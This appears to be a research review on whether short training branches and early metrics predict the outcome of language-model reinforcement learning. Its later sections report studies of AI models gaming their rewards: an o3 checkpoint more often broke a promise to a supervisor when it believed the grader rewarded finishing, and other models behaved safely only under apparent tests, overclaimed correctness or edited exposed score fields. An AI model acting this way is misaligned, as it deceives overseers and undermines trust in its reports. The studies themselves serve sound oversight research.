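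Each run takes 3,200 steps if every round trains from scratch. Run D makes no early cuts, so a slow starter can win there. But Hyperband normally draws new random settings for each run, so a particular slow starter may appear only in run A, where it could be cut early.

### How fast early ranks lose their value

According to *PriorBand* (2023), successive halving performs strongly only when results on small and large budgets correlate highly. The paper counts a tuning task as highly correlated if the Spearman correlation between scores at 10% of the budget and at the full budget is at least 0.8. In the simple model, a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to ranking about 80% of pairs correctly.

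Early scores can be much less predictive on real tasks. *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (2018) compared settings for neural networks on budgets from 400 seconds to three hours. Results at neighbouring budgets were closely correlated, but results at the shortest and longest budgets were not correlated. Most of the sampled settings were good, and according to the paper, including more bad ones would probably have raised the correlation. Early scores can separate bad settings from good ones and still fail to rank the good ones, as they did in the language-model populations of Xu and colleagues. The correlation should therefore be lower for a team whose candidates are all sensible than on a benchmark full of random settings.

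Chavarro Polania (2026), in *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, took twelve recipes for pretraining small language models through stages of 5 minutes, 10 minutes, one hour and 12 hours, on two machines with different chips. The score was bits per byte, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. The table ranks the three recipes that reached the last stage by their average scores. The recipe name "Greedy" comes from an earlier study and does not mean that the recipe led the short runs here.

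| Recipe | Parameters | 5 minutes (of 12) | 10 minutes (of 9) | 1 hour (of 4) | 12 hours (of 3) | Bits per byte at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50.3 million | 9th | 4th | 1st | 1st | 0.932 |
| "Greedy" | 39.8 million | 10th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd | 0.951 |
| Narrow | 33.0 million | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 0.965 |

The "greedy" recipe came second at 12 hours, 0.019 behind the reference, a gap larger than the 0.010 margin for equivalence. The narrow model, which had actually led the short runs, came last of the three.

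Dropping the lower-ranked half of the recipes after five minutes, or 0.7% of the final budget, would have eliminated the two that finished first and second. They stayed in because Chavarro Polania had decided in advance to keep certain reference recipes regardless of their early rank. After one hour, or 8% of the budget, the three recipes were in their final order.

Model size probably explains much of the reversal. A smaller model processes more text per minute, which helps at first, while a larger one has more room to improve. Branches of one run have the same model size, but they can still differ in speed, for instance if one samples more answers per prompt. The study also used different seeds at each stage, so training time may not account for every change in rank. Nine recipes never reached 12 hours, so one of them might have beaten all three that did.

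### Benchmarks for tuning reinforcement learning

The data for a much larger test already exist for games and simulated robots. In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) trained three algorithms on up to 21 tasks each, with 256 settings per task and ten seeds per setting. They report rank correlations above 0.85 throughout training between results on a small set of tasks and results on the full set at the same point in training. These correlations show that a few tasks can represent many, but they don't measure how well early scores predict late ones.

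The paper does offer two indirect clues about whether early ranks match final ones. First, Becktepe and colleagues plotted learning curves for settings from the worst to the best, and most rose gradually without sudden drops. However, settings so far apart in quality are easy to rank. Second, they compared tuning methods on a budget equal to 32 full training runs. A method called SMAC did about equally well with and without Hyperband, which stops weak runs early. If early ranks were badly misleading, the Hyperband version should have done worse. But on the PPO algorithm, even random search and PBT were hard to tell apart from the two SMAC versions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

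*HPO-RL-Bench* (Shala, Arango and colleagues, 2024) provides full reward curves for every combination of settings in its search spaces, covering six algorithms and 22 tasks. According to Becktepe and colleagues, it also has a version in which two settings, each with three possible values, can change at two points during a run, which is close to a ready-made branching experiment. Neither benchmark's headline results include how well partial-budget results agree with full-budget results, though anyone could calculate this from the curves.

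Staged budgets have also been used to tune language model training. Chen and colleagues tuned GRPO with several methods, each limited to 48 hours. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a method that combines Hyperband with a statistical model reached an average accuracy of 78.1% over four tasks. Random search, whose trials took four times as long, reached 77.6%, and an untuned standard recipe reached 75.9%. But on GSM8K, the Hyperband method scored 81.7%, below the untuned recipe's 83.5%. Short trials let a team test more settings, but these results are little evidence that short trials identify the right ones.

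Their own method also runs most of its trials on a much smaller model. To check this, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model with the same five settings and found a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings. Only one of the ten pairs of settings swapped places, and a random ordering would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. This result supports testing on a smaller model but doesn't show that shorter runs are reliable. High learning rates were an exception, because they worked well on the small model but caused overfitting on the large one.

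### Scores before reinforcement learning

Language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning, and teams often pick the fine-tuned model with the highest score for that second stage. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by fine-tuning many versions of several models and then training each version with GRPO on mathematics.

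The researchers found two ways to raise a model's score after fine-tuning without raising its score after reinforcement learning. Training for more epochs (passes through the same examples) kept improving the fine-tuned model, but the result after reinforcement learning stopped improving or got worse. Fine-tuning on the shortest example answers also gave quick gains, but those models scored lower after reinforcement learning than models trained on answers of mixed length.

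Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors, such as pass@64 and the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model overfits. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each prediction and the final pass@1, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Predictor | Llama 8B, varying epochs and amount of data | Mistral 12B, varying epochs and amount of data | Llama 8B, varying choice of examples | Mistral 12B, varying choice of examples |
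|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |

The held-out loss has no values in the last two columns because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Pass@1 was still useful. In the simple model, a Spearman correlation of 0.75 corresponds to about 78% of pairs in the right order, and 0.95 to about 90%.

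Pass@64 probably works as a predictor because it reflects how much GRPO has to learn from. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 25%. The first always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@64 is also 25%. Every group of its answers gets identical rewards, and the model learns nothing. The second has a 25% chance of solving each problem, so its pass@64 is almost 100%. Most groups of its answers contain both right and wrong ones, so the model can learn from them.

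The correlations may be somewhat too high. Kang and colleagues scored each model by its best result over several runs and checkpoints. They also left a third model, Qwen3, out of the correlations because its final results hardly depended on the fine-tuning, so there was little difference to rank.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found a similar relation using measurements taken before reinforcement learning began. They applied GRPO to checkpoints from the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. But a high final score can reflect a high starting score rather than a larger gain. Their 4-billion-parameter model started and finished higher than the smaller one but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding mathematical text to the smaller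 model's pretraining did increase its gain.

### When the best score picks the worst model

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) found a case in which pass@1 before reinforcement learning was a misleading predictor of the results afterward. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for five different lengths of time, with three seeds each, then trained all 15 models with the same 400 steps of GRPO. The table shows averages over the seeds.

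| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before RL | Entropy before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 0.227 | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 0.163 | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 0.156 | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 0.171 | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 0.120 | 48.1% | 55.3% |

Across the 15 models, pass@1 before reinforcement learning had a Spearman correlation of −0.75 with the peak pass@10. The correlation was +0.69 for policy entropy and +0.57 for pass@64. A team that followed the usual rule would have picked the 5.8-epoch model, which had the lowest peak.

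However, the 15 observations contain only five distinct conditions, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily with the length of fine-tuning will correlate with the outcome, even if it has no effect on it. The size of the reversal also depends on the test. The last two columns come from separate evaluations, so the 5.8-epoch model can score higher after training than at its "peak". The gap between the best and worst models is 32 points in the first evaluation and 9 in the second. The order is still mostly reversed in the second, but pass@10 there was lower after GRPO than before it for all five lengths, so by that measure the best choice was to skip this GRPO run.

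A second model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, showed no reversal. Its pass@1 started between 35% and 41%, and its peak pass@10 was between 86% and 89% for all four lengths of fine-tuning. These models had the same pass@10 ranking before and after reinforcement learning.

Aphale and Liu explain the difference by how often GRPO gets a usable group of answers. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all eight answers in a group receive the same reward with probability

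(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸.

By this formula, more than half of groups are useless when p is below 8.3%. The 5.8-epoch Qwen model started with p at 18.7%, which makes 19% of groups useless. In one seed, p fell to 2% by step 200, which makes 85% of groups useless. The DeepSeek models started with p far above 8.3%.

The calculation applies the average success rate to every problem, which understates the share of useless groups. If a model solved half of the problems 37.4% of the time and the other half never, its average would also be 18.7%, but 51% of its groups would be useless. The threshold is therefore a rough guide, and a team can count the useless groups in its own training logs.

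Measurements taken early in the GRPO run predicted the peak slightly better than those taken before the run. Entropy at step 10, 2.5% of the way through, had a correlation of +0.82 with the peak. Entropy at step 150 had a correlation of +0.75, and the relative fall in entropy between the two steps had one of −0.69. The low-entropy models started the run with low entropy, so much of this signal existed before the first update.

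The correlations were harder to turn into rules. Aphale and Liu propose flagging a model whose entropy is below 0.18 before reinforcement learning, and stopping a run whose entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. They set both limits using one seed. Even in that seed, both rules passed the 3.8-epoch model as acceptable, though it had the second-lowest average peak. The first rule also flagged the 1.9-epoch model, which the paper recommends.

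Raising entropy artificially did not help either. Label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability over all possible words, raised the 5.8-epoch model's entropy and increased its pass@1 to 60%, but its peak pass@10 during GRPO was only 21%, the lowest in the study. The added variety was mostly irrelevant words rather than alternative solutions.

### A cheap trial run: the Model Collapse Step

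Measuring a model before training cannot show how it responds to training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proposes a short trial with self-generated rewards. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program rewards those that agree with the majority. This makes the model give its most common answers more often. If the majority is usually right, accuracy improves for a while. Eventually the model settles on wrong answers that agree with each other, and the reward no longer reflects correctness.

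The Model Collapse Step is the first step at which the accuracy of these rewards drops below 1%. He et al. measured it for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families and compared it with each model's gain on AIME 2024 after one training pass through 17,000 problems with ordinary, verified rewards. Models that took longer to collapse gained more. The collapse step predicted the gains at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

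The trials also used fewer tokens than full training. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models lasted 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that the trials took 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full training, which is 5.6 times as many. The saving is smallest for the models that last longest, which are the ones a team would most like to find. By the same accounting, full training takes 38 times as many tokens as a trial of 14 steps, but only 2.7 times as many as a trial of 195 steps.

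The sample is also small, with only seven models that fall into two clusters. Three collapsed within 22 steps, and the other four lasted at least 112. A trial that separated the two clusters but ordered the models within each at random would still have an average Spearman correlation of 0.75. The result therefore supports using the trial to rule out unsuitable models more than using it to choose among good ones. The gains are also noisy because they come from AIME 2024 alone.

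The definition He et al. give depends on how often the self-generated rewards are accurate. Checking that would seem to require at least some known correct answers, although they present the method as needing none.

### Gains that separate runs share

The studies so far predict one overall score per model. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) instead asked which individual problems improve. Duan compared eight training runs that started from one 1.5-billion-parameter model and ten from another. Most of the runs came from different research groups and used different data and algorithms. Duan measured each run's gain on competition problems that the starting model solved less than about 10% of the time.

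Runs from the same starting model tended to improve on the same problems. Duan split the runs into halves and correlated the halves' average gains on each problem to estimate the highest correlation any predictor could reach with the average over all runs. The estimate was about 0.9 for both models. The gains depended more on the starting model than on the problems, since the two models' average gains correlated at only 0.25.

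The gains from one finished run therefore helped predict the gains from the next. The two correlated at 0.52 for the first model and 0.34 for the second. Measurements of the starting model, combined with a larger model's success rate, correlated with the new run's gains at only 0.33 and 0.17.

The figures for a single run matter more to a team that uses branches. The part that all runs share accounted for only 28% and 36% of the variation in one run's gains, and sampling noise accounted for another 5% and 7%. The remaining 67% and 57% were specific to the run. Shared gains should also appear in the no-change control, so they cancel when the team subtracts the control's score. The effect of an intervention must therefore be in the run-specific part, which also includes random variation from the seed. Duan's runs don't show how much each contributes, because each recipe normally appears only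 once.

### Choosing a model and choosing an intervention

Kang et al., Bansal et al., Aphale and Liu, and He et al. varied the starting model for reinforcement learning and kept the training recipe largely fixed. A team that branches a run starts every branch from the same checkpoint and varies the recipe instead. The branches therefore begin with the same pass@64, entropy and Model Collapse Step, so these measurements can't rank the interventions before the branches have trained.

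The tuning studies are more relevant because they vary the settings, but they train each setting from the start, while an intervention begins partway through training. Aphale and Liu also tested one recipe change, adding a KL penalty, on two of their models with a single seed. The penalty lowered peak pass@10 by 14 points for the 1.0-epoch model and by 7 points for the 5.8-epoch model. The researchers compared peaks, not early scores, so the test does not show whether a short branch would have led them to reject the penalty.

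Pass@64 could still help at the end of a branch. Suppose a team applies each intervention for 100 steps and then returns every branch to the same settings. The branches are now different starting models that face identical training, which is the situation Kang and colleagues studied. A branch with a lower pass@1 but a higher pass@64 might be the better choice. If the interventions stay on, the later training also differs between branches, and the evidence applies less directly.

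Even in the favourable case, the correlations would probably be lower than 0.9. A hundred steps of GRPO are likely to change a model less than several epochs of fine-tuning, so the branches would be closer together and harder to rank. Measuring pass@64 also takes a lot of computation. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem, which comes to 128,000 answers for a test of 500 problems. A 100-step branch that generates 256 answers per step needs only 25,600 for its training. A team could instead sample 64 answers for each of 100 problems, but the result would be noisier, and the extra computation might be more useful for running a longer branch.

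## Behaviour that changes late in training

Some interventions aim to change how a model behaves rather than how well it scores. For example, a team might penalise false claims of success, or rewrite a grader so that the model stops cheating on coding tests. A short branch then has to predict the behaviour as well as the score, even though the reward may not measure the behaviour and it may be very rare at the checkpoint where the branch starts. There is less evidence on this than on predicting task scores. The main studies follow a trait across the checkpoints of ordinary runs or model its growth mathematically, and none compares short branches with full-length ones.

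### A growing tendency to side with the grader

A model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its developers want, a tendency known as reward-seeking. It is hard to observe, because both motives lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

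1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks. The more the behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model.

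The documents need to describe two parties in conflict. In early trials, when the documents described only one party, models attributed the same goal to the other parties.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from one run of OpenAI's o3 that trained for capability and included no safety training. They began with harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to favour the grader over each of the other parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Its preferences among the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

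They then tested honesty on the earliest and latest checkpoints. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

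A short branch would probably have missed this change. If the gap grew evenly, it would grow by about 3 points over a branch covering 5% of the training between the two checkpoints. That is less than the standard error of the difference between two branches' gaps, which is about 5 points with 300 attempts per belief, as in this test. Each measurement also requires two additional fine-tuned models.

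There is good evidence that the method measures something real. Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward, and found an average gap of 86 points on one coding habit, compared with 33 for the original model. They also considered other explanations for the trend in o3, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

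But the o3 result comes from only one run. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and the effect did not replicate. The models and their training differ, so both results could be right, and a team can't assume that reward-seeking will grow in its own run, or that it won't. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 work, recommends checking for reward-seeking during training and not only after deployment.

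### How a trait spreads

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, along with any other traits those answers happen to have. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

- s is an answer's trait score, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't.
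- T is the average trait score over all the model's answers.
- ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability.

The second term covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, such as flattery, because the same answer gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it.

For a yes-or-no trait that appears in a share p of answers, the first term becomes p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀), where ω₁ is the average factor for answers with the trait and ω₀ is the average for the rest. If p is 10%, ω₁ is 1.09 and ω₀ is 0.99, the share rises by 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points, in one step.

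Training can strengthen a trait even if the trait doesn't cause the reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options, and most versions of the training included a hint from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. After 100 updates, models whose training hints had been right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Models whose hints had been right 25% of the time, no better than guessing, ended with almost no tendency to follow wrong hints. A branch of 100 updates would have caught this change.

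The equation closely fit the measured changes, but the researchers stress that it explains past changes and doesn't forecast later ones. A forecast also needs an assumption about how ω will change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces another framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures behind unwanted traits.

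### A rare trait with three possible endings

The simplest assumption is that ω₁/ω₀ stays constant, so each step multiplies the trait's odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. A factor of 1.007 doubles the odds about every 100 steps. The table compares this case with two others, for a trait that starts in 0.1% of answers.

| Step | Constant pressure | Pressure that fades | Pressure that grows |
|---|---|---|---|
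| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.20% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.14% |
| 500 | 3% | 0.6% | 0.20% |
| 900 | 34% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0.6% | 50% |

Under constant pressure, the trait's share p is still below 1% at step 300 and passes 50% just before step 1,000. The share grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is 250 times as large at 50% as at the starting share of 0.1%.

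The fading case follows from a toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post about when training produces reward-seeking. In each training environment, a model earns an average reward of S when it reasons about how to get reward and L when it relies on ordinary skill. Reward-seeking spreads while S is higher than L, but training stops favouring it if ordinary skill catches up. In the table, the advantage shrinks evenly to zero by step 500, and the trait levels off at 0.6%.

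The same model suggests that a wider variety of training tasks favours reward-seeking, if reward-seeking transfers between tasks better than ordinary skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more variety it needs to take over. Adding new kinds of task could therefore increase reward-seeking much later in training, with little sign of it in a short branch. The post presents this as a hypothesis and calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic.

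The growing case comes from a toy model by the research group Geodesic, in which the push towards a strategy is proportional to its advantage times its probability. A rare strategy's probability therefore hardly changes at first, then rises suddenly. In the table, a trait growing this way is at 1.1% after 900 steps and 50% after 1,000. GRPO scales its advantages differently, so a real curve would not match these figures exactly.

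Geodesic also gives an example in which the model appears to learn the right behaviour first. The model can solve only 80% of the tasks, so honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, while cheating always earns 1. If cheating starts out rare, the model mostly learns to work honestly. Once it does so almost every time, its average reward is close to 0.8, so honest work earns no more than the average, but cheating still earns 0.2 more. With enough further training, the model switches to cheating. A branch that ended during the honest phase would show a rising score and very little cheating.

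Chance also matters, because at 32 answers per step, a trait found in 0.1% of answers appears only about three times in 100 steps. In Geodesic's small-batch simulations, two equally rewarded strategies started out equally likely, and random draws in the first few steps often determined which one took over.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports an extreme version in a real model. Zhong let a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model grade its own answers during 600 steps of GRPO, and all 60 runs ended up behaving somewhat differently. Some of the trained models claimed to have feelings, and one praised its own drafts to raise its reward. This was a toy project with an unusually open-ended reward, but Feng and colleagues also found a wide spread with an ordinary one. A single branch is therefore weak evidence of how an intervention affects behaviour that the reward doesn't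 specify.

### Properties that move early

Other properties change quickly and then level off. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on mathematics. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally strengthened, and those associated with wrong answers weakened. Both groups levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

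The most detailed evidence concerns monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from a model's written reasoning what influenced its answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured it mainly by adding hints to questions and asking another model, the monitor, to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected answers the monitor catches times the share of unaffected answers it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.56.

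Researchers trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, for 800 steps on six data mixes, with no reward for monitorability. The table shows gains averaged across the two models, and the last column adds the gains from the two phases.

| Training data | Gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
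| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Most of the gain came in the first 300 steps for every mix, partly because of how the researchers measured it. The early gain uses the best checkpoint from those steps, and the later gain starts from that peak, so noise inflates the first and lowers the second. This noise is unlikely to explain gains as large as 0.15, but it could account for a small later decline like the one in mathematics.

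The table also allows a rough test of short-run prediction. The early gains put 13 of the 15 pairs of mixes in the same order as the totals. They tie code with mathematics and wrongly put instruction-following data ahead of the full mix. This is a good result, although 300 steps is more than a third of the run, the totals include the early gains, and each mix had its own run from the start.

Xiong and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to branching, because it changed the data partway through. They trained on everything except instruction-following data for 600 steps, then on instruction-following data alone for another 600. Peak monitorability was 0.64 for the larger model and 0.57 for the smaller one, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 in runs without the switch. Those runs were 400 steps shorter, so extra training may explain some of the difference.

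Monitorability can also conflict with the goals of other interventions. Monitorability scores tended to be higher when policy entropy was lower, so a change that keeps answers varied may make the reasoning harder to monitor. Training the smaller model on hard problems for 400 steps gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems. A team that promotes a branch trained on harder problems for its long-run accuracy should therefore check its monitorability too. Task performance can't replace this check, because it was only weakly related to monitorability and the direction of the relation varied between models and subjects.

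An early gain may not last in a much longer run. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RLVR places no limit on how far a model's reasoning can drift from ordinary language. In the paper's experiments, this drift arose when the model had to learn a kind of reasoning that the base model could not produce. A short branch on familiar problems could show monitorability improving and miss later drift on harder problems.

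### Shortcuts that good scores hide

A behaviour can also get worse while the task score improves. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four controlled environments, each with a loophole that let models earn more reward. The models learned these shortcuts:

- Behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests.
- Claiming too often that their answers were correct.
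- Copying text to do better on an automatic measure of quality.
- Changing a score field that the environment had left exposed.

Models often found the loopholes without being told to look for them. In some cases, the normal performance score stayed level or rose while the shortcut became more common. Such cases are harder to detect than the problem in the WildSci run, where the test score fell even though the validation score rose. A team that tracked only the ordinary score might miss the shortcut, however many seeds or test questions it used.

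The study supports testing for specific shortcuts in every branch, but its environments contained deliberate loopholes, so it doesn't show how often such shortcuts appear in ordinary training. Several of the shortcuts lasted longer when models learned them through reinforcement learning than when they learned them by imitating another model's answers. Promoting a branch with such a shortcut could therefore be hard to undo without returning to an earlier checkpoint.

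### What a short branch can detect

A short branch is most useful for behaviour that is already fairly common. If an intervention doubles the odds of a behaviour that appears in 5% of answers, the share rises to 9.5%, and a team needs about 500 answers from before the intervention and 500 from after it to detect the change reliably. For a behaviour that starts at 0.1%, detecting the same doubling takes roughly 23,000 answers each time. These figures account only for sampling noise, not for differences between training seeds.

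Some behaviours are common enough to measure in a short branch because an earlier stage of training introduced them. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traces two unwanted behaviours in a version of Gemini, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples. A reinforcement learning branch that starts with such a trait can show fairly quickly whether an intervention reduces it. For rarer traits, a team can use tests that provoke the behaviour, such as the broken-promise task, so that the measured rate starts higher. The result then applies to that kind of situation and may not carry over to ordinary use.

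The growth rate can also be more informative than the level. Suppose cheating rises from 0.1% to 0.2% over 100 steps in one branch and stays at 2% in another. At step 100, the first branch ranks better because it cheats less. But if its odds of cheating keep doubling every 100 steps, its cheating rate overtakes the second branch's at about step 435 and passes 50% near step 1,000. Comparing each branch's change in log-odds with that of the no-change control would show the danger earlier, provided the team had enough answers to measure the change.

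Soubki and colleagues' method may reduce the number of answers needed. A team can take answers the model wrote at the checkpoint and calculate how likely the branch is to write each of them. If answers that involve cheating have become more likely relative to the rest, cheating is spreading. Reusing the same answers removes some of the sampling noise, but the set still has to include enough examples of cheating. The estimate also becomes unreliable when the branch differs greatly from the checkpoint.

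Projecting the growth rate forward is much less certain. Like the improvement rate of a task score, the growth rate can change after the branch ends, as two of the three cases in the earlier table show, and it is hard to measure precisely. If the behaviour rises from 5% to 9.5%, with 500 answers sampled before the rise and another 500 after, the 95% range for the doubling time runs from about 60 to 350 steps. Even if the growth rate stayed constant, the behaviour could pass 50% anywhere from about 200 to more than 1,100 steps after the branch ended. The estimate is good enough to justify extending the branch and measuring again before promoting it, but too imprecise to predict when the behaviour would take over.
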